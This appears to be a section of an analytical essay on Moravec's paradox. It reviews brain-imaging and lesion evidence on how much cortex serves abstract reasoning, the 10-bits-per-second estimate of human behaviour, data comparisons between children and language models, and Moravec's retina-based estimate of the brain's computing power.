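The second half of the allocation claim is that little of the brain serves abstract thought. Researchers test this with particular tasks, usually mathematics, logic, planning and unfamiliar puzzles. They look for tissue that becomes active during these tasks, and for injuries that make people worse at them. The results also bear on the dependence argument, because they show how much this tissue overlaps with the tissue people use to see and move.

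### The cortex that hard problems have in common

Roughly the same patches of cortex become more active when almost any mental task gets harder. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) mapped the network in 449 people using three comparisons. In the first, people watched for a picture that matched the one two places back or, in the easier version, for a picture they already knew. In the second, they judged whether two pairs of patterned shapes differed in the same respect or, in the easier version, whether shapes matched on one named feature. In the third, they either did sums that they heard or listened to a fable and answered a question about it.

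Of the 180 areas in each hemisphere, 27 were more active for the harder picture task, the harder shape task and the sums. Ten of these, the core, responded especially strongly and were especially strongly coupled with one another. The network is scattered over the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, and includes parts of the basal ganglia and cerebellum. The 27 areas are 15% of the total number, but areas differ in size, so their share of the surface may be different. If the two shares are similar, the network takes up less than a third of the cortex that Van Essen did not assign to any sense or to movement.

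Both versions of the picture task require people to see pictures and press buttons, so the comparison leaves out the brain activity involved in doing so. We therefore cannot tell from the map whether people could do the harder thinking without the rest of the brain.

The network is also not cleanly separate from perception and movement. Three of the 17 areas outside the core share their names with monkey areas that help to control eye movements, reaching and grasping. But the network probably does more than move the eyes during difficult tasks, because one core area lies just in front of the frontal eye field. Two areas in the temporal lobe also responded to sums that people only heard, although researchers had often attributed such activity there to vision.

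Assem and colleagues suggest that the network selects the parts of a mental operation and combines them. This would make the network important for planning. Their suggestion is consistent with the disorganised behaviour of people with damage to certain frontal and parietal regions.

### Injuries that impair reasoning

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is little help. Psychologists usually measure it with puzzles, such as finding the missing figure in a pattern. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), Woolgar, Parr and colleagues studied 80 patients with injuries to limited parts of the cortex and traced losses of fluid intelligence to particular frontal and parietal regions.

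Those regions lie next to areas that serve language, so damage to the language areas could have been the real cause. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this in the same 80 patients. They used scans of healthy volunteers to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand system or the language system, then added up the probabilities for each system across the injured part of each patient's brain. They also estimated how well each patient would have done on the puzzles before the injury.

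Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. Damage to the language network made no detectable difference (0.04). Damage to the language network, but not to the multiple-demand network, predicted how many words beginning with a given letter patients could produce in a minute. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients, so the multiple-demand network matters, but most of the differences had other causes, including errors in estimating patients' earlier scores.

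A separate study of 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), also found that general intelligence depended on limited parts of the frontal and parietal cortex and the fibres connecting them. But *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), which tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on a standard set of pattern puzzles, found that only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, especially if the damage was on the right. Scores did not depend on whether the multiple-demand network was damaged, or on how much.

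This study is larger, but its test of the network was weak in two ways. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had injuries that missed the network completely. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the extent of damage to the network as the share of each injury that fell inside it, so a small injury entirely inside the network would count as more extensive than a large one that destroyed more of the network along with much else. The evidence is still stronger for the frontal part of the network than for the parietal part, because patients with damage further back did as well as healthy people.

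Damage to later visual areas seems to matter little for these puzzles. Woolgar and colleagues found that patients with larger injuries to the occipital and temporal lobes did not lose more fluid intelligence. But both Woolgar's and Cipolotti's groups excluded people with serious visual problems, so we can't tell how damage to the earliest visual areas would affect reasoning. The right frontal network that Cipolotti and colleagues identified also extends into the ridges containing the primary areas for movement and touch, even after they tried to correct for the tendency of injuries to damage neighbouring regions together.

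### Professional mathematicians

Advanced mathematics is probably the clearest example of abstract thought. For *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists with the same level of education. Each participant heard 72 mathematical statements, from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and 18 about nature and history. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". Participants had four seconds to decide whether each statement was true, false or meaningless.

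The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general ones right. The humanities specialists did as well on the general statements but got only 37% of the mathematical ones right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics activated the same regions on both sides of the brain, in the prefrontal cortex, along the intraparietal sulcus (a deep groove in the parietal lobe) and in the lower temporal lobe. Simple arithmetic and the sight of numerals activated these regions in both groups. The statements did not mention numbers directly, and removing the few that referred to them indirectly left the result almost unchanged. Geometry produced slightly more activity than the other branches in two regions towards the back of the brain, but algebra did not rely on language areas more than geometry did.

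Difficulty alone can't explain why mathematics activated these regions, although they largely coincide with the multiple-demand network. Amalric and Dehaene report that even the easiest mathematical statements produced more activity than the hardest general ones. Another possible explanation is that people work out the truth of a mathematical statement step by step, but mostly search their memory for a historical fact. The network could then serve any kind of step-by-step reasoning, and Amalric and Dehaene themselves suggest that it serves various kinds of flexible, abstract and novel reasoning.

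The general statements activated other parts of association cortex, including the angular gyrus in the lower parietal lobe, the front of the middle temporal gyrus and the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex. A later review, *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2018), rejects the idea that the brain stores mathematics in the same general system as history, geography and famous people. But judging a statement about debt and slavery in ancient Greece is also fairly abstract. If abstract thought includes such judgements, it uses a good deal more tissue than the multiple-demand network, and the amount is hard to call "little", as the allocation claim does.

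### Language and reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people think in language. Some hold that language is at least partly the medium of thought, and others that it is a code for communicating thoughts that exist in some other form (*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*).

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has gathered much of the evidence for separating language from abstract thought. The workshop report *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* gives her definition of the language system as a network of left frontal and temporal areas that retrieves words from memory and builds sentence structures. It responds to written, spoken and signed language but, according to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, not to mental arithmetic, music or computer programming. In the mathematicians,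 too, reflecting on mathematics activated almost none of the areas that process sentences. The one small overlap, in the left frontal lobe, disappeared when Amalric and Dehaene analysed each person separately. They also report that studies comparing closely matched verbal and logical problems found a similar separation between language and logic.

The language network becomes active when people work out what is happening in a picture, even without words, but people can do this without most of the network. Two people with massive damage to it and severe language loss could still judge almost as well as healthy people whether the event in a picture was plausible.

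Fedorenko regards large language models as a new kind of model organism for studying language. If her account of the brain is right, a system that matched only the language network would have matched very little of the brain tissue people use to reason. That would undercut a remainder argument that started from machines' success with language.

### Old circuits with new uses

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for reading. Stanislas Dehaene proposes that learning to read reuses a patch of visual cortex that already recognised other things. As people learn to read, part of the left visual cortex responds more to letters and less to faces. Amalric and Dehaene found something similar in mathematicians, who responded more strongly to formulas than humanities specialists did, and less strongly to faces in a region on the right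 side of the brain. They say they do not know whether mathematical training caused the weaker response to faces.

In a lecture, Dehaene (2017) applied the same model to higher mathematics, proposing that mathematics recycles brain areas for time, number and space. The strongest support comes from monkeys, which have neurons tuned to particular quantities in parietal and prefrontal regions like those the mathematicians used. But arithmetic and advanced mathematics could overlap for other reasons. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari, who reviewed the paper, pointed out in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that nobody yet knew whether arithmetic lays the foundation for higher mathematics or whether expertise changes how people do arithmetic. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians to see what changed.

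A study of children comes closer to such an experiment. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned 53 children at the age of five or six, when they were finishing preschool or starting school, and scanned 35 of them again two years later. The children judged spoken statements such as "Three plus three is six". Even at the first scan, the mathematical statements activated a network like the adult one. Over the next two years, parts of the network responded more strongly, and there was weaker evidence that it spread into tissue it had not used before. Recycling predicts that this tissue previously had another function, but Morfoisse and colleagues say that researchers have hardly begun to study whether it did.

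The philosopher Michael Anderson generalized the idea in a 2010 review. He argued that the brain routinely builds new abilities by combining old circuits, which can keep their earlier uses. Abilities that appeared later should then draw on more widely scattered areas, because more circuits were available by then. He found this pattern in brain-imaging studies, where language used more scattered areas than vision did. This fits his argument, but language might also need scattered areas simply because it involves sounds, meanings and mouth movements.

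### Maps of ideas

The brain's navigation system provides a different kind of evidence for reuse. It includes grid cells, which are in the entorhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. As a rat explores a box, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. An fMRI scan of a person cannot pick out single cells, but it can measure the combined signal from many. Because a triangular grid looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, this signal should vary with cos 6(θ − φ), where θ is the person's direction of movement and φ is the orientation of the grid. Researchers have found this pattern in people exploring virtual places.

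In 2016, Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens looked for the same signal in an abstract space. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes their experiment, in which the two dimensions of the space were the lengths of a bird's neck and legs. Volunteers first learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for another four, and chose the symbol they would reach. The ratio between the changes in the legs and the neck gave the direction of travel through the space. Activity in the entorhinal cortex and several other regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, rose and fell six times over the full range of directions.

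People can see the lengths of a neck and legs, so this space isn't very abstract. Park and colleagues used a more abstract one. Volunteers learned how competent and how popular a set of entrepreneurs were, then chose partners for them to work with. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* cites this work as evidence that people represent others' traits on maps like those they use for physical space. Viganò, Bayramova and colleagues (2023), in *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations*, report grid-like maps when people search their memory for concepts. But brain activity in the space of vowel sounds did not show this hexagonal pattern, according to the title of the vowel study.

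Even a reliable grid signal during abstract thought could come from a general learning procedure rather than a borrowed navigation circuit. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, simulated such a procedure, which groups similar experiences together. It produced grid-like responses in navigation tasks because an animal wandering round a box visits all parts of it fairly evenly. It produced less regular responses when it learned concepts, where examples are sparser and can vary in more ways. On this account, navigation and abstract thought both use the general procedure, and neither depends on the other. The results about birds and entrepreneurs fit this account about as well as they fit the reuse of a navigation circuit, because the experimenters arranged both sets of examples on a regular two-dimensional grid.

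### Whether concepts consist of sensations and movements

Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory would, if correct, give the dependence argument much stronger support. He proposed that a concept is a partial re-enactment of earlier experience. On this view, thinking of a hammer reactivates some of the visual, touch and motor states that occurred when the person saw and used hammers. Barsalou extended the theory to abstract concepts such as truth. Someone who hears that there is a balloon above a cloud can imagine the scene and compare it with the sky, and he suggested that the concept of truth grows out of experiences in which the two match.

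Some evidence supports re-enactment. In 2004, Hauk and colleagues reported that reading words such as "kick", "pick" and "lick" activated parts of the motor and premotor cortex close to or overlapping with those for moving the foot, the fingers and the tongue.

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied in 2008 that this activity might be a by-product. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but salivating was not how they recognised it. Similarly, the brain may understand "kick" through a more abstract representation, with activity then spreading to the motor cortex because the two are connected. They pointed out that after brain damage, some patients can no longer use objects such as hammers correctly but can still name and recognise them. They suggested that sensory and motor activity still adds detail to a concept when a particular situation calls for it.

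This reply should be taken seriously, because the results on pictures of events and the language network show that a network can be reliably active during a task that people can do without most of it. Under a theory in which concepts consist of sensory and motor states, damage to the relevant areas should impair understanding along with perception and action. Patients who recognise a hammer but cannot use it are a problem for the strongest version of this theory, but less of a problem for a version in which a concept draws on many senses and so could survive the loss of one part.

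### Three kinds of dependence

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three ways that reasoning could depend on perception and movement. The dependence could lie in evolution, if the brain could acquire reasoning only by modifying older circuits. It could lie in childhood, if nobody can learn to reason without sensory and motor experience. Or it could lie in thinking itself, if an adult needs sensory and motor tissue each time they reason.

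The human abilities to think about number and space plausibly evolved from older circuits. Monkeys have a sense of number in similar parts of the cortex, and Morfoisse and colleagues note that fish and even bees have one too, which they take as a sign of an ancient origin. Bees are weaker evidence than monkeys because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and they have no cortex, so evolution may have produced a sense of number more than once. There is much less evidence about which older circuits evolution might have modified for logic and long-range planning.

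Children probably need experience to develop, but no single sense or limb seems essential. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene reported in 2018 that three professional mathematicians, one blind from birth and two since childhood, used the same parietal, temporal and prefrontal regions for mathematics as sighted mathematicians. Kanjlia and colleagues had found in 2016 that the intraparietal sulcus also responds to arithmetic in people born blind. In both studies parts of the visual cortex were active too, which fits the evidence that it can take on other work in blind people, but it had not simply replaced the usual regions.

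People born without arms or legs can also have normal intelligence. Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported in 2016 that a few people born with missing or very short arms understood, predicted and remembered other people's hand and arm actions as well as anyone else. They could not have done this by re-enacting movements they had made themselves. But people born without limbs can still see, hear, feel and move their eyes, and blind mathematicians can explore shapes by hand. These cases show that abstract thought does not require any one sense or kind of movement, but they leave open whether it requires some bodily contact with the world.

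Language shows why we should consider how thinking develops separately from how adults think. Woolgar and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence does not depend on the language system in adults, but accept that language may help to build some abilities in childhood. In his lecture, Dehaene cites a similar proposal by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, that language lets people combine their early systems for number and space and go beyond the limits of each. Similarly, a child could need sensory experience to form a concept, then use that concept as an adult without reactivating the sensation.

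When people reason about new problems, they seem to depend on frontal cortex and perhaps parietal cortex, and there is little sign that they need the primary sensory areas. But some regions people use for mathematics also deal with space and the sight of numerals. This partly supports Narayanan's doubt that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, though it doesn't show that a person must imagine seeing or moving to reason.

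The evolutionary dependence would not apply to a machine, because engineers do not have to build abilities in the order in which animals evolved them. A machine would still need the knowledge that children gain as they develop, but it might acquire that knowledge in a way no child can. Blind mathematicians show that people can learn in different ways and still reason similarly, but no one has grown up with text as their only contact with the world, so the human cases cannot settle whether text would be enough.

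To think, a machine would need to do whatever useful work the shared tissue does in people, such as keeping track of quantities or positions, though it would not need a camera or an arm for this. This weakens the discount argument, because some of the parietal and temporal cortex that a forecaster might label sensory and subtract may do work that mathematics needs.

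## Whether more tissue means a harder problem

The difficulty argument treats the size of a brain region as a sign of how hard it would be to build a machine that does the same work. A task can be hard because it needs a lot of computation per second or a lot of stored information, or because researchers need a long time to find a method. Many tasks are hard in only one of these ways. Forecasting the weather takes enormous computation, but physicists have known the main equations for over a century. A telephone directory holds a lot of information, but anyone can look up a number in it. Some proofs fill only a few pages but took mathematicians centuries to find.

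Brain tissue both computes and stores information, because the synapses that store what an animal has learned also process each new signal. We therefore can't tell from an area's size which of the two it needs. Size is an even worse guide to how hard it would be to discover the method the area uses, which was McCarthy's objection to Moravec. A function might also take up a lot of cortex for fairly mundane reasons.

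### Enlarged maps

The brain's topological maps are distorted. The fingertips take up more of the map for touch than the whole back, although the back has many times as much skin. In the primary visual area, roughly half the tissue serves the area within 10 degrees of the centre of gaze, which is about 2% of the visual field.

The enlarged regions are those where the senses pick up the finest detail. A camera with twice as many pixels in each direction produces four times as many numbers, and a program that looks for edges at every pixel has to do four times as much arithmetic, without having to change. Cortex that provides sharper vision or touch therefore indicates more computation, but not a method that was harder to find.

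The brain saves tissue by moving the eyes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, largely because of circuits in the retina. People rarely notice because they can look directly at anything that interests them. If the whole visual field had as much cortex per unit area as its centre, the primary visual area would be about 25 times as large and would cover more than half of the hemisphere that Van Essen measured. A person with that much visual cortex would see more, but an engineer copying their vision would not need to discover any new principle.

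### The same detectors at every point

An edge can appear anywhere in a scene, so the visual system needs edge detectors everywhere. According to Zheng and Meister, the human primary visual area contains about 10,000 modules called hypercolumns. Each occupies about half a square millimetre and has a complete set of detectors for one small patch of the visual field. They estimate that each module has about 100,000 neurons, for a total of a billion. That estimate may be too high, since it implies about twice the neuron density that Ribeiro and colleagues found.

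Artificial networks for vision have the same need. AlexNet, which greatly improved image recognition in 2012, starts by comparing the picture with 96 small patterns called filters. Each filter is 11 pixels high, 11 pixels wide and three colours deep, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, the parameters that determine what it responds to. The 96 filters have 34,848 weights in total, and the network applies the same filters at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. If every position had its own filters, this layer would have 34,848 × 3,025 weights, or about 105 million, which is more than the roughly 60 million in the whole of the real network.

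The network does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the positions share their weights. At each position, it multiplies each of the 34,848 weights by the brightness of a pixel, which comes to about 105 million multiplications per picture.

A brain can't share weights in this way, because a synapse is a physical connection in one place. Cortex that did this layer's work would need about 105 million synapses, even though 34,848 numbers would be enough to describe them. Counting each synapse as a separate parameter would overestimate the information in this tissue by a factor of about 3,000, though the count would be about right as a measure of computation.

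Biology can also specify many neurons with a short description. Zheng and Meister note that the human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Cells of each type are spread across the whole retina, and their type determines which cells they connect to. A change in one gene can therefore alter the wiring in the same way at thousands of points. Zheng and Meister describe the shared filters of artificial networks as copying this arrangement.

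The copies in a brain are not exact, since the visual system handles the centre of the visual field differently from the edges. No known mechanism transfers a learned connection from one patch of visual cortex to another, so each patch has to learn from experience separately. Repetition also explains less of the cortex than the example might suggest, because beyond the small primary visual area the maps become less regular and the neurons respond to larger parts of the scene.

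Even within one system, the parts that do most of the computation can store little. In AlexNet, the first five layers do more than nine tenths of the arithmetic but hold less than a tenth of the parameters, because they reuse the same weights at many positions. The last three layers, which don't share weights this way, hold the rest.

### Slow neurons and short deadlines

A computer can also save hardware by working through the positions in turn. A processor performing a billion multiplications a second, one after another, would finish AlexNet's first layer in about a tenth of a second. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. If one set of neural detectors needed 10 milliseconds for each position, it would take 30 seconds to cover all 3,025, too slow for an animal to catch food or avoid a branch. The brain has to process all the positions at once, so it needs more tissue for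 each additional position.

Carrying signals quickly also takes up space, because thick nerve fibres conduct faster than thin ones. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe a nervous system as a set of components that trade speed against accuracy. A brain that needs both speed and accuracy has to use more space and energy.

Reasoning rarely has such strict deadlines. Zheng and Meister cite chess research which found that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A small region can do a lot of computation if it has enough time. Suppose one area is a tenth the size of another and equally active for its size. If it works on a problem for an hour, it does 360 times as much computation as the larger area does in the second it takes to recognise a scene. The amount of tissue the brain devotes to a task might therefore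 depend more on how quickly the task must be done than on how much computation it needs.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's main result is an estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. This rate seems at first to show that thought needs very little of the brain.

The measurement starts with how many different things a person might do in the next second. If action *i* has probability *pᵢ*, an observer's uncertainty about the action is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. The rate is *H* minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the task and everything the person had done so far. That remaining uncertainty is zero for someone who makes no mistakes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), which discusses the estimate in connection with brain implants, explains that only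 differences that change the outcome of the task count. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts but not how hard the person presses it, because only the choice changes the text.

An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

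Slow fingers could explain this rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, players inspect the cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 65/5.5, or 12, bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5 bits per second.

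Psychologists have obtained similar figures since the 1950s. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies that people gain information at a constant rate. Zheng and Meister put that rate at about 5 bits per second, and cite 10 to 12 for Fitts's experiments on rapid arm movements from the same decade. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

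The senses can supply far more information per second than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister calculate that each of the 6 million cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Together the cones can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The retina compresses this signal before it reaches the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which can fire about 50 times a second at two bits per pulse, so it carries at most about 100 million bits per second. That is still 10 million times the rate of behaviour.

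The slow rate depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's table includes 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, though they say the figure for speech leaves out much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) also cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, but only about 13 for the words. These differences are small compared with a factor of 10 million.

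A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out control of the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks and memories, but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculated a rate of about 465 bits per second for posture. The calculation uses 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, checked 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10).

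That calculation treats every joint position as equally likely at every moment, a mistake that Zheng and Meister avoided for typing. Joints move smoothly and in coordination, so an observer could predict most positions from the previous ones. The true figure should be well below 465, but Sauerbrei's point still holds, because someone who walks across rough ground while talking makes many useful adjustments that a typing test would not record. The figure of 10 bits per second is best read as the rate at which people make deliberate choices.

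*Spare Capacity*, a post on the blog Do the Math, uses the estimate to support a version of the allocation claim. It suggests that conscious thought must be a very small fraction of the whole if we rate the body's processes in operations per second. The estimate doesn't show this, because it measures how many alternatives a person chooses between, not how much work goes into the choice. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys at most five bits by picking one, whether the player is a beginner moving at random or a grandmaster who has thought for half an hour.

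Zheng and Meister are puzzled by how much brain tissue serves slow processing. They say the prefrontal cortex contains about as many neurons as the primary visual area, roughly a billion, yet it seems to deal with a handful of slowly changing goals and rules. A realistic simulation of simple decisions needed only 2,000 neurons. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 and can navigate, court and fight, so the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Meister told The Transmitter that there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex needs so many.

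If more tissue means a harder task, prefrontal cortex presumably does something much harder than the simulations do. Zheng and Meister suggest that it may have to keep changing which information the brain uses. A driver looks from the road to a mirror to the speedometer, and has to process each differently. Making tea involves about 45 such subtasks. They also warn that researchers may be underestimating prefrontal cortex by studying it with very simple tasks, such as repeated choices between two options. If researchers had only shown monkeys a rotating propeller, they would have concluded that visual cortex does little more than signal which way the propeller turns. The low rate of behaviour is therefore poor evidence that reasoning is easy to reproduce.

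### What a child sees and what a model reads

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that people learn more from vision than from language because vision supplies far more data. Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, quote his comparison and present it as developing Moravec's argument. LeCun says that by the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the child's visual cortex has received about 10¹⁵ bytes. The language models of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has received 50 times as much data.

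LeCun's figure is equivalent to about 140 million bits per second, close to Zheng and Meister's limit for the optic nerve. But a child who took in only 10 bits per second over those 16,000 hours would have acquired 72 million bytes, and the model's text is almost 300,000 times larger. So the child has far more data than the model if we count everything that reaches the brain, but far less if we count only what a person can put to use.

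Neither count is a good measure of what a child learns. The raw signal is repetitive, since what a person sees changes little from one moment to the next. The low count leaves out anything the brain learns but cannot report. Zheng and Meister reply to this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adjusted to a world where most lines were within 20 degrees of vertical. Learning that lines occupy 40 degrees of a possible 180 takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

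However, this example covers only the new range of angles, which two bits can describe. A child also learns what hundreds of objects look like from different sides and how they move. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly proposed how the brain could absorb such information faster than people can perceive and memorise it. Some artificial networks learn by predicting the missing parts of pictures, and they use far more information from each picture than a viewer could report afterwards. This shows that such learning is possible, but brains may not learn this way.

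Erdil disagrees with LeCun and holds that leading AI systems already use much more data than a brain does. He doesn't say how he counts the brain's data, and a different method could reverse his result. Amalric and her colleagues scanned a mathematician who had been blind from birth, and that case also counts against LeCun's conclusion. The mathematician does advanced mathematics without any of the 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, so the size of the visual stream is a poor guide to how much reasoning depends on it.

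Zheng and Meister also estimate that the brain has about 10,000 times as much storage capacity as it could ever fill from experience and the genome together. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and if each can store about five bits, together they can hold roughly 50 terabytes. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The calculation depends on the disputed figure of 10 bits per second, but if it is even roughly right, the number of synapses in an area greatly overstates how much a machine would need to know to do the same work.

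### Age, selection and the genome

If size is a weak guide to difficulty, the difficulty argument has to rely on its evolutionary premise, that old abilities are hard to copy because evolution has had longer to improve them. Erdil, who uses a version of this premise to forecast which jobs AI will automate first, thinks age alone is not enough, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing a predator sooner helps an animal regardless of its companions' abilities, but unusual skill at communicating is of little use if its companions lack it. Perception and movement are both old and valuable. General reasoning beyond the level of chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have improved it much, since even a trait as useful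 as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory.

The size of the genome limits what evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so carrying two bits, which makes about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Erdil notes that describing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. Part of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, and we share much of the genome with plants. He concludes, much as Cannell does, that the genome can specify a layout, a learning procedure and some basic instincts, but not the strengths of individual synapses.

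It is therefore hard to take Moravec literally when he says that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. But the limit is much looser for circuits that repeat. At one byte per weight, the 34,848 shared weights in AlexNet's first layer would fit into about 35 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the genome. If each position in the image needed its own weights, that layer would take up about a seventh of the genome. Evolution could therefore have specified the early stages of vision in some detail, but it had far less room for facts about particular things, such as what a knife is for. Moravec's remark is more plausible for detecting edges or keeping one's balance than for common sense.

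We also can't work out from the size of the genome how long engineers will need to find a method. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, so the instructions that evolved must fit within that, but short instructions can still take a very long search to find.

The premise also assumes that a new ability uses new circuits. Anderson and Dehaene have argued that mathematics and language reuse older ones. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought reuses a system that first guided animals towards food, and point out that memory champions memorize long lists by imagining a walk through a familiar place. If abstract thought runs on circuits that natural selection has been improving for hundreds of millions of years, it may be harder to reproduce than its recent origin suggests. But selection improved those circuits for other purposes, so people could still be inefficient at arithmetic, as Moravec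 believed.

Nobody can observe past selection directly, so Erdil proposes judging it by how much people vary. He expects most people to be about equally good at an ability that selection has acted on for a long time. Genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He thinks this also explains why the paradox is surprising. People call a task easy when nearly everyone does it well, so they think chess is harder than language and language is harder than controlling muscles, when the true order is the reverse.

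Gymnastics and basketball seem to contradict this, because the best athletes are far better than an average person could become with training. One could answer that walking and running are older skills, and that people differ less in them. The fastest marathon runners take about two hours, while someone who walked the whole way would take about nine. This gap is hard to compare with the one between an average chess player and a champion, because race times and chess results have no common scale.

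Low variation can also have other causes. Everyone practises walking for years, while few people practise chess, so Erdil recommends comparing people with equal training. Easy tasks are a more awkward case. Nearly every adult in a society with schools can count to ten, so ability hardly varies, but counting is a recent skill and machines could do it from the start.

Erdil calls his account speculative and acknowledges that it assumes evolution still had room to improve the old skills. If evolution had quickly reached the best possible design, the remaining hundreds of millions of years would have added nothing. He treats AI's poor performance on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that longer optimisation leads to much better systems. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the evolutionary account is supposed to explain why those tasks are difficult for AI.

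The pattern may also be less well established than its fame suggests. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) says that nobody has tested it empirically. A fair test would use a broad sample of tasks, including some that are easy for both people and machines and some that are hard for both, and would record how old each skill is before looking at how well machines do it.

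## Estimates of computing power based on shares of the brain

Forecasters have used the size of brain regions to estimate how fast a computer must be to match a person. They find a part of the nervous system whose work a computer can already do, measure how much computing that takes, and divide by the part's share of the brain. If a part makes up a thousandth of the brain and its work takes a billion calculations a second, the whole brain should need a trillion calculations a second.

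### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the retina because researchers understood it unusually well and robot programs already did something similar. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, and each fibre reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image. Moravec treated this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. He knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore takes

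1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He later called the second step a "risky extrapolation". It assumes that every cubic millimetre of the brain computes as much as a cubic millimetre of retina. That includes the frontal cortex, the cerebellum and even the connecting fibres of the white matter.

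Moravec's estimate changed with his method. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. For *Mind Children*, in 1988, he started from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, explaining that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Both of these last two estimates put the retina at a billion operations per second. His 1998 chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by those neuron counts would put the whole brain at 10¹² rather than 10¹³.

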